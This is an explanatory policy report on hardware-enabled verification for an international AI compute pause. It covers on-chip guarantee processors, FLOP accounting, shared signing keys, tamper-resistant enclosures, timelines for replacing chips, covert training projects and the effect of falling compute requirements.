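The narrowest choice is to approve one exact program. The approvers would sign a hash of the code and the model's weights, and the chip would run nothing else. This is comparatively easy to check, but every bug fix would need a new signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest permanent approval for some jobs of this kind, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place. That would be risky, since people may not discover a model's dangers until long after its release. Approving a general-purpose tool without restrictions would allow nearly everything. PyTorch, a standard software package for neural networks, can train models as well as run them.

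Approving a model rather than a program would let companies improve the software around it. The chip would then have to check that the software did not change the model's weights, which would require some analysis of the workload.

Approving a kind of work, such as all inference, would give users the most freedom but be the hardest to enforce. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to do it. The chip could keep detailed logs for a human auditor, though this would reduce secrecy. It could try to identify the type of work from power use, memory and network traffic, but a cheat could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Developers could have access only to software with no forbidden functions. Or they could declare each operation as it happened, while the guarantee processor repeated a random sample to check the declarations.

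Petrie and Aarne would put the most ambitious research into the last option. They want a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. Because 100,000 chips working on one job would produce about a gigabyte of declarations every second, the processors would have to summarise them together instead of each storing a full copy.

**Counting FLOP across a cluster.** A limit on FLOP avoids the need to classify the work, but chips that share results must avoid counting the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip added the total it received to its own, A would count 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. In the FlexHEG design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and attaches the list to any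 data it sends. A processor that receives two counts for the same chip keeps the higher one. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still stop training just below the limit, save the model, and load it again as if it were new data. The draft treaty has the same loophole, because it doesn't add together the compute used in a series of small runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor certify where large amounts of outside data came from, or that the chips accept such data only after a delay. If chips stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. That would slow a cheating developer considerably, but an agreement meant to last decades would need the audits.

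A chip cannot detect everything about how its computations are used. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, points out that hardware can attest only to what it can meter, such as FLOP, words processed or running time. People must judge whether the work did any harm. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws, which performs the same computation whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer could also train many modest networks separately and combine them into a larger system, and no single chip would have an obvious way to detect this.

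To enforce a halt, a short list of permitted work seems more practical than a definition of dangerous work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers banning everything above a moderate FLOP limit, with exceptions. Chips that serve customers could run a few approved models, while researchers could apply for broader licences. This would inconvenience scientists, but mistakes would mostly block harmless work rather than allow a forbidden training run. These limits would not stop someone from using an approved model to help design the next one.

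### Who holds the signing keys

*Resourced Authority* locates authority over the hardware in the key that signs licences. A treaty would also have to share control of the key that signs Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia's signature makes firmware valid on its chips, so anyone with that key could issue firmware that ignored licences. If the United States and China shared control of the licences but left the firmware key with an American company, China would have little reason to trust the system.

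The usual solution is to require signatures from several parties. A chip stores the public keys of, say, five parties and accepts new firmware only if at least three have signed it. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. A supermajority could still impose rules on one country, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto.

Letting governments veto new firmware creates a problem if the old firmware expires. Chips would stop working once their firmware was more than, say, three months old, so that owners had to install new rules. A government could then refuse to sign the next version until it got something it wanted, while every data centre in the world approached shutdown. It would have even more leverage if it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips.

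Letting any one government extend the old rules would remove this threat, but after both powers agreed to stricter rules, one could secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres. Attestation would reveal this on the chips that inspectors could check, but the government might claim that the others were lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority of signatories for extensions, which doesn't help when there are only two, since both would have to agree. They also propose keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that a secret extension would leave a gap in the sequence. They leave the details to further research.

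One advantage of a halt is that its rules could start out strict and only become looser. Nobody would have to force owners to install updates that loosened the rules, so the firmware wouldn't need to expire. But if the firmware didn't expire, governments couldn't make owners fix security flaws or accept a lower FLOP limit as algorithms improved.

Operating licences raise a similar choice about how many governments must sign. If a licence from any one government were enough, each could keep its own chips running indefinitely, so the licences would not enforce a halt. If every government had to sign, any of them could shut down the others' data centres. One compromise is a baseline, a small set of uses that no one can revoke, such as approved inference or any work on a very small cluster. A refusal to sign would then stop AI development without stopping hospitals or banks from using existing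 models. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline after the chips had shipped.

The signatories would also have to protect the keys. Al Ramiah and colleagues list forged licences as a major risk, and anyone who stole a signing key could make as many as they liked. Losing every copy of a key would be just as serious, because no chip that depended on it could get another licence. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends distributed backups, secure storage devices and different keys for different batches of chips. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer.

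### Hidden functions

Even with shared keys, each government would worry that the other had built a secret way to disable its chips or read its data. Such suspicions already arise over chips with no treaty functions, as in the dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20. People have also long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

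Publishing the design would help, and open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer a starting point. But experts can miss a subtle weakness in a finished design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the most sensitive parts jointly, with each side justifying its choices to the other. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because physical security is less developed than cryptography.

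If the two sides couldn't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would receive the same inputs, and the chip would run only if their outputs matched. A backdoor in one would then be of little use for secretly approving forbidden work, though it could still disable the chip by causing a mismatch. China could also make the enclosures for American chips and the United States those for Chinese chips, which would give each a strong motive to make them hard to open.

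FlexHEG reduces the amount of hardware that both sides have to trust. Nobody can fully inspect an AI chip with billions of transistors, but the guarantee processor can check just its inputs and outputs. The same reasoning led Cankaya to keep fast, untrusted chips separate from the simple computers that check their output.

Inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring production and testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand, with detailed imaging of some of them. If a factory secretly added 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. That many H100s would be enough for a forbidden training run, so a 37 per cent chance of missing them all is uncomfortably high. Testing one device in 330 would raise the chance of catching at least one to 95 per cent, but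 would mean examining about 18,000 of the chips Nvidia expects to make in 2026.

That calculation assumes that a test always recognises an altered chip, which is optimistic because some sabotage is barely visible under an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. One cheap measure is to assign finished chips to customers at random, so that a government that had compromised a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

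### Years in the owner's hands

A chip might spend five years in a building controlled by the state it is supposed to restrain. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Evidence of tampering may be enough to deter a state that cheats covertly, because it wants to stay in the agreement and fears being caught. A state that has openly left the agreement has no such fear, so only a chip that disables itself would hinder it.

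A tamper-evident enclosure could use seals and cameras like those at nuclear sites. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, often including a fine mesh of wires in the walls, and a battery to keep them running when the power is off. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys and may permanently destroy part of the chip. The enclosure must work with openings for air or liquid coolant, because the processor gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

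Small security devices already use such enclosures. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell the only four devices that Petrie and Aarne found with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken those four, though someone did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost for each additional chip. If opening one took a specialist team a week, unlocking 10,000 would be a huge and conspicuous project. But if the first success gave the team a method it could apply cheaply to the rest, the enclosure would provide little protection.

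An attacker might extract a chip's private key and use it to sign false attestation reports. They might also tamper with the chip to disconnect its meter or disable the part that halts it, or induce faults that make a security check give the wrong answer. Firmware can also contain ordinary programming errors. Petrie's off-switches avoid the risk of key theft because checking a licence requires only a public key, and in the main design the chip holds no secret. They are still vulnerable to a mistake that all the blocks share, so he recommends mixing blocks of different designs on each chip. He mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars, and treats resistance to a state as a more ambitious goal.

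Intel's SGX is a public example of how such security fails. It was built into Intel's processors to protect programs and their data even from someone who controlled the rest of the machine. Researchers broke it repeatedly, with attacks including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some deduced secrets from side effects of the computation, and others induced faults. Intel had great expertise and strong commercial reasons to get SGX right, and these attacks were published research, not the secret work of an intelligence agency. Because a flaw of this kind affects every chip with the same design, in a treaty system it could make millions of attestation reports unreliable at once, and the first government to find it would have no reason to tell anyone.

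*flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device. If this were possible, governments could let the chips go anywhere without tracking them. Petrie and colleagues concluded a year later that it was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, and that inspectors would still have to visit the chips and keep a register of their locations. For the first generation, then, the chip's own controls would supplement inspections. They would make cheating harder while the agreement lasted and might delay a state that left it.

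### Bugs, updates and lost speed

Checking data takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would need about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, encrypting everything it exchanges with its memory about 11 per cent, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 per cent. This is another reason to put the guarantee processor on the network card, though less of the chip's data passes through it there. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the overhead. Ansari notes that the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor remains an open question.

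Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that owners might accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if political leaders were committed to the system. Five per cent of the cost of Colossus 1, for example, would be $465 million. Supplying duplicate parts from two rival blocs might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent.

False alarms could be expensive too. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly detected tampering each year and destroyed its chip, a world stock of 20 million chips would lose 2,000 a year. Enclosing a whole rack would simplify cooling and installation, but a single false alarm could then destroy dozens of chips. Repairs are also difficult, because opening an enclosure to replace a part looks much like tampering. Designers could include spare chips and leave the enclosure shut when a few fail.

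Every firmware release would be a risk. If a signed version has a serious flaw, an owner can keep exploiting it by not updating. A licence can require a minimum firmware version, but an owner with a three-month licence can ignore a fix for three months. Shorter licences would force owners to update sooner but cause more interruptions, and a faulty mandatory update could stop legitimate work around the world. Governments would therefore want to test each release on a small share of chips first, even though the delay would give a cheat longer to exploit the old flaw.

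## How long compliant chips would take to make and install

Making treaty-compliant chips and installing them would each take a long time. Chip companies would first have to develop a secure design and put it into production. Owners would then have to replace about 20 million older chips, many of which could keep working for years. Governments could shorten the wait by fitting monitoring equipment to the chips already installed, but that equipment isn't ready either.

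### From research to a working data centre

The research could take from months to many years, depending on whose attacks the chip has to withstand. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years of serious technical work. By its estimate, filling the gaps in existing security features would take moderate effort, and most of the time would go into making chips resist tampering, or at least reveal it.

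One practitioner, who had asked semiconductor companies about their schedules, estimated in 2026 that a change to the processor itself takes more than two years to reach customers, even when engineers know what they want to build. Adding a small controller to the circuit board might take a few months, while changing the memory could take much longer because memory is scarce. New firmware takes one to two months in practice, and a company can add it at almost any point in production.

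At "tape-out", a designer sends a new processor design to the foundry to be made into a physical chip for the first time. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes roughly six months, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI readies its own silicon to challenge Nvidia* (2025). If the resulting chips have a serious fault, the designer has to correct it and tape out again. Rival governments would also want time to attack the first samples of a treaty-compliant chip, and each successful attack on the circuits could add another six months.

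Production then builds up gradually. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calls its sales growth the fastest in the company's history, but Nvidia expected it to bring in only 20 per cent of data-centre revenue that quarter. If Vera Rubin had been the first compliant generation, most of what Nvidia sold to data centres that quarter would have lacked the new features.

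A compliant chip would also need space on production lines that are already full. CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders see chip manufacturing as the main limit on new computing capacity. It quotes a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was reaching its production limits and would be adding capacity into 2027.

Installation also takes time. According to the practitioner, about a year passed between the release of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them.

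### Nvidia's release schedule

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with a larger version, Rubin Ultra, and then a new generation, Feynman, which the practitioner expected in 2028. The practitioner thought that if Nvidia had agreed to changes immediately, new firmware could have reached most Rubin chips, and new boards and possibly new silicon could have been ready for Feynman.

If Nvidia accepted a change to its silicon in December 2026, chips with that change would not reach customers until 2029, probably too late for the first Feynman chips. Later Feynman chips could still include it, because a company tapes out new versions of a generation over several years.

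The schedule may also slip. Analysts at SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028 (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). They blamed the midplane, a circuit board that connects the rack's other boards. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap version after customers objected. A week after the report, Nvidia said that its roadmap was "intact" but did not address the reported delay (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

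If the report is right, a circuit board delayed a flagship product by about a year. An extra controller is far simpler than a midplane, so the estimate of a few months may still be realistic. But a tamper-responsive enclosure around a whole rack, with cooling and cables passing through its walls, would be closer to Kyber in difficulty.

### Published estimates

The published estimates are hard to compare because some cover only developing a mechanism and others cover installing it. They also assume different opponents.

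In 2025 MIRI used the CNAS report's figures for a state that might cheat in secret but would suffer badly if caught. On that assumption, an ideal mechanism would take two to five years to develop, and a weaker but possibly workable one would take months. MIRI cites CNAS's estimate that producing new secure chips would then take about four years, but hopes that retrofitting old ones would take only one or two if inspectors were already tracking them. With the ideal mechanism, the total is six to nine years for new chips and three to seven for retrofits.

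MIRI counted the two to five years from 2025 because it knew of no significant progress since the CNAS report. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* would cut about a year from the estimate for the ideal solutions, but it notes that CNAS seems to have assumed that chip companies would lead the work, which they have not done for protection against tampering.

The evidence so far seems to fit MIRI's view better. The first proponents of FlexHEG, the design with a separate guarantee processor, believed that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In mid-2026 a reviewer of Plan A's verification methods found little progress since the original paper. This doesn't prove that the engineering is harder than the proponents thought, because the concerted effort they asked for hasn't happened. But their forecast is of little use until someone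 funds that work.

Estimates for monitoring existing chips are shorter. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, including building a neutral data centre and new monitoring devices. Cankaya aims to design a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months using parts that manufacturers already make, but that time excludes the remaining research.

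| Source | What would be ready | Time | Opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner (2026) | New firmware | 1–2 months | Not stated |
| Practitioner (2026) | An extra controller on the board | A few months | Not stated |
| Practitioner (2026) | New silicon, from request to first sale | More than 2 years | Not stated |
| CNAS | Security features hardened against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | Varies, from mild to openly hostile |
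| MIRI, citing CNAS | An ideal mechanism, before production | 2–5 years | A state cheating in secret |
| MIRI, citing CNAS | New secure chips, after development | About 4 years | The same |
| MIRI | Retrofits, after development | 1–2 years | The same, with chips already tracked |
| Forecasting AI Futures | CNAS's ideal mechanism | About 1 year less than CNAS | The same as CNAS |
| Astral Codex Ten | Plan A's monitoring technology | 1–2 years | A rival government trying as hard as it can to cheat |
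| Harack and colleagues | Monitoring devices and a neutral data centre | A few years | States, on pessimistic assumptions |
| Cankaya | Installation of network taps and related equipment | Weeks or months, as a goal | A state and its companies, cheating in secret |

The weakest protection is the quickest to introduce. A government could have basic licensing within a few months of a decision, but it should not expect that licensing to stop another state's laboratories. Petrie warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware off-switch at a single point.

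### Replacing 20 million chips

Once every new chip complies, the time needed to replace the old ones depends on production:

**Years = Existing stock ÷ Annual production**

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and forecast that Nvidia would make 5.9 million in 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would take 3.4 years to replace them all. Production by other companies would shorten this. Nvidia supplied about 65 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025. If the other companies' chips were as fast as Nvidia's, world production would be about 9.1 million a year and replacement would take 2.2 years. Most of their chips are slower, so the number made each year is probably higher and the time a little shorter.

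This calculation assumes that owners give up one old chip for each new one. In practice, they have mostly been adding new chips and keeping the old ones. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and all the new chips comply, the share of old chips after *T* years is

**Old share = g⁻ᵀ**

If the stock doubles every year, for example, *g* is 2 and the old chips are a quarter of the total after two years. The table compares this illustrative rate with growth of 30 per cent a year, which is roughly what Nvidia's 2026 output would add to the present number of chips.

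| Years after all new chips comply | Old share, 30% growth | Old share, doubling | Old chips still in existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20.2 million |
| 1 | 77% | 50% | 20.2 million |
| 3 | 46% | 13% | 20.2 million |
| 5 | 27% | 3% | 20.2 million |
| 10 | 7% | 0.1% | 20.2 million |

As old chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power, a state that left the agreement would be less able to use its old chips to overtake everyone else. But all of the old chips would still exist, so they could still be used for a single forbidden training run.

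Some old chips would fail or become too expensive to run, but an owner who retires a working chip can sell it or leave it in a warehouse.

### Replacement during a halt

If a halt kept the total number of chips constant, the share of old chips would fall only when owners handed them in. Production might also be much lower, since the MIRI agreement could stop or cap it.

A cap would be less of an obstacle if governments counted computing power instead of chips. Nvidia's 2026 chips average about 3.9 H100-equivalents each, so one could replace several older chips. The last column below assumes the average old chip is about as fast as an H100.

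| Compliant chips made each year | Years to replace old chips one for one | Years to replace their computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 million (rough world output in 2026) | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 5.9 million (Nvidia's output in 2026) | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 million | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 20 | 5.2 |
| None | Never | Never |

With a cap of a million chips a year, matching the old chips' total computing power rather than their number would cut the replacement time from twenty years to about five. Owners would hand in roughly four old chips for each new one, keeping the same capacity and using less electricity. Inspectors would need to destroy the old chips as the new ones arrived, or the exchange would increase the world's computing power during a halt.

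China would find it harder to replace its chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If Huawei made only compliant chips, at its expected 2026 rate of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, replacing them all would take a little over two years. But if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Based on Nvidia's 2026 output, that would be 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, and replacement would take almost nine years.

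Nvidia could make the same amount of computing power in about a month. China would be exchanging chips it controls for chips an American company designed, so it would first have to trust the new hardware.

### Waiting, retrofitting or switching off

The first strategy is to delay the agreement until compliant chips are available. This would avoid the cost of temporary equipment, but governments would have no verified limits for at least two years, and factories would keep making chips without the new features. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia alone would add nearly 12 million of these chips in two years. The stock to replace would then be about 32 million, and replacing it at that rate would take 5.4 years instead of 3.4. Waiting makes sense only for someone who thinks dangerous AI is still many years away.

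A second possibility is to retrofit the existing data centres and replace their chips later. Plan A comes close to this. Under it, the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that would let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that this software might not be ready in time and suggests cruder kill switches until it is.

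The cost looks bearable. An interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya expects governments and companies would accept monitoring if it cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs.

Important parts of the equipment needed for retrofitting are still experimental, including the memory wipe for destroying half-trained models. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo, wiping a whole rack reportedly took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might avoid much of this problem, but someone would have to build and test that arrangement too.

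Switching off every chip that inspectors cannot check would need the least new technology but cost by far the most. A data centre with 200,000 chips would lose about $28 billion in revenue if it stayed off for a year, based on the figures in Cankaya's example, which is several times the estimated cost of all of Plan A's initial verification hardware. IFP warns that, without better technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it, because governments would have to rely on measures such as mass inspections or shutdowns.

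The strongest plan would combine shutdowns with retrofits, and replace existing chips with compliant ones as they became available. The cost would depend mainly on how long the sites stayed off, so finishing the monitoring equipment before an agreement would save a lot of money.

### Preparing before an agreement

If the United States and China reached a deal in 2029, as in Plan A's scenario, and only then asked for compliant chips, the first ones would arrive in 2031 at the earliest. Replacing the old chips would take another two or three years if production stayed as large relative to the existing stock as it is now. Companies could save the first two years by designing and testing the chips in advance.

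Selling compliant chips before anyone needs to restrict them could save more. CNAS points out that governments need not use the security features as soon as they are installed. If every new chip carried dormant features for the two years before an agreement, and the world's computing power doubled each year, three-quarters of that power would be ready for licensing on the agreement's first day. Switching off the remaining chips would cost about a quarter as much as switching off everything, and perhaps less, because those chips would be the oldest.

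Chip companies have little reason to add such features for a treaty that doesn't exist. CNAS proposes that the US government promise them access to export markets if their chips meet a security standard, which would reward the research without public spending. The Chip Security Act would instead impose a legal requirement.

**Test facilities.** Researchers need expensive hardware to practise attacking a monitoring system. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a complete rack more than $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to set up test facilities, partly with hardware donated by AI companies. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help lead the consortium. The 200,000-chip data centre in Cankaya's example would lose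 at least as much as a test cluster costs if it were switched off for a day or so.

IFP also proposes that the consortium run a competition to test the equipment. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the equipment better than a laboratory demonstration, because the people trying to evade it would have time, money and full access to their own machines.

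The next step would be a verifiable pilot data centre that runs real AI work with all the monitoring in place. It would show whether the parts work together and what they cost, and American intelligence agencies would help look for ways to evade the monitoring. IFP expects that several pilots would be needed.

IFP gives no price for a verifiable data centre, but it cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND for a related project, a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from theft. RAND estimated that a small proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full commercial version $277–345 million. A verifiable data centre would need different equipment, so these figures indicate only the rough scale of the cost.

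Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects that were under way in mid-2026. Amodo was building a system that used network taps and recomputation for a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, was testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers had technical authority over Lucid's test plan and was publishing the results, including the failures.

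These projects are small. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures, and that most of the promising technologies have no working prototype. Cankaya also describes a shortage of talent and money, but thinks small demonstrations built from ordinary networking parts could closely resemble the equipment a treaty would need.

The known funding comes from charitable grants and some government money. Alexander, for example, has recommended grants for organisations developing Plan A's monitoring technology. IFP wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation to start programmes too. It cites the precedent of Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. IFP also asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year,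 though that budget would cover much more than verification.

Commercial customers might eventually pay for some of the development. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that data-centre companies could use the same technology to prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged their customers' work. It recommends a publicly backed programme with open research, which would also help foreign engineers examine the results.

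If American companies prepared alone, their work could still be wasted. If Chinese engineers later found a flaw in the silicon that firmware could not fix, the corrected version would take at least two more years to reach customers.

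## How long a pause could hold

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, the monitoring equipment works and the limits are in force, a pause could still end. A government could cheat, dangerous training could come to need too little computing power to detect, a country outside the agreement could do the forbidden work, or a member could leave. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that these risks grow with time, so governments should aim to get what they want from a pause within a decade or two.

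### A project in hiding

Plan A assumes a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. In a year, these chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 6,000 times the MIRI limit, so the project could easily manage one large training run. Yet the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. In Plan A's branch about a Chinese project, superintelligence seems to arrive around 2044, some 14 years into the pause, whereas an unrestrained race would have produced it in about a year.

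The hidden project is slow because developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. It uses roughly half of them for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, the project would need 200 years to do what the rest of the world could do in one. If it rose with the square root of computing power, the project would need about 14 years (√200 ≈ 14), which happens to match the scenario.

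The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, but the square-root rule shows how much depends on the number of hidden chips. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. With that many chips, the rule gives eight years.

Leaked algorithms could shorten the time much more, and under Plan A the hidden project could read what companies publish. If published methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level each year, 500,000 chips could do what 100 million did at the start in under five years. If they cut it to a tenth, this would take a little over two years. One of the plan's authors replies that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, so regulators would hold back algorithmic progress. The estimate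 of more than a decade depends on regulators succeeding at this.

The hidden project could skip some of the research by stealing one of Plan A's later models, which match the most gifted people. If each copy needed 50 chips, it could run 10,000 copies, and each could work on many problems at once. Someone could carry a one-terabyte model out on a small storage drive even with slow network connections, so the plan also has guards search everyone who enters or leaves. MIRI's halt would leave less to steal, because nobody would be training such models.

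AI systems that help with research are a further uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one early sign of their effect. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that would normally take very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. In the same collection, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. They would also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research which found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computing to develop and test.

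The starting date matters for the same reason. One of Plan A's authors would worry much more about covert projects if the agreement began after AI had automated coding, and is comfortable with the scenario partly because its agreement begins a year earlier.

The hidden project would also become harder to sustain over time. If it had a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. A project lasting 14 years would therefore need spares or a secret supply of new chips, so factory controls would still matter long after the opening inventory.

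### Falling requirements

As better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, the limit has to fall at the same rate to keep covering it:

**New limit = Old limit ÷ aᵗ**

Here *a* is the factor by which the computing needed for that capability falls each year, and *t* is the number of years. Published estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3 after separating the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, or 9 for the models with the best algorithms at the time. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and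 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It identifies the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, measures how quickly that compute fell, and averages the results using subjective weights.

Starting from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, these rates would have the following effects:

| Yearly factor | Limit after 3 years | Limit after 5 years | Time until the limit is 10²² |
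|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 2 years |
| 60 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 13 months |

Once the limit fell to 10²² FLOP, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed it in under three weeks, so governments would have to shrink the permitted cluster too. If the rule had to tighten by a factor of 3 each year to stay as strict as it is today, the permitted cluster would shrink to about two H100s after two years.

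The bottom row also shows the danger of extending these trends. One H100 can perform 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in about three seconds, and it is hard to believe that three seconds of computing will produce a capable language model five years from now.

Ho gives several reasons for caution. Researchers often have to guess how much computing a model took, and companies can train models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure progress. One of his own earlier estimates assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and a critic showed that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Existing estimates also miss much of the progress in training after pre-training.

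A pause would probably stop some of the measured algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important innovations help more as training runs get larger. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Companies that scaled up their training therefore gained efficiency without inventing anything new. An agreement that kept training runs small would remove that source of progress. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the study extrapolated a long way to the sizes that an agreement would regulate.

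Other progress would continue. Ho thinks much of it comes from better training data, including text written by AI models. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took 3 per cent of the computing. If that ratio held for a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, someone could make a near-copy with 3 × 10²³, well below MIRI's limit. A halt would stop developers from making better models to imitate, but they could still use the existing ones.

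Cheaper hardware also makes a pause harder to hold, even though it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP a training run needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a $100 million training run would cost about $70,000 after five years. Limits on chip production could keep prices up, but they would also make old chips more valuable to smugglers.

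### Whether to restrict research

If better algorithms could end the pause, governments might try to stop people from finding them. MIRI would forbid some research outright, while Plan A would require companies to publish. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would instead let only researchers with security clearance learn advanced methods, make sharing those methods a serious crime, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The critic notes that Google published the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on it.

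One of Plan A's authors answers that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant objects that if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could secretly use it, and neither could tell whether the other had. The critic admits that this would be very bad news, but still prefers it to publication because secrecy would delay superintelligence.

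Regulators might also fail to recognise the research they need to stop. One commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the method also makes the model more capable, but American regulators have few staff and many other complaints. Companies elsewhere copy the method before the regulators act. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Slowing it by half would still double the 4.2 years in the table to 8.4, because the yearly factor would fall from 3 to about 1.7 (half as much on a logarithmic scale).

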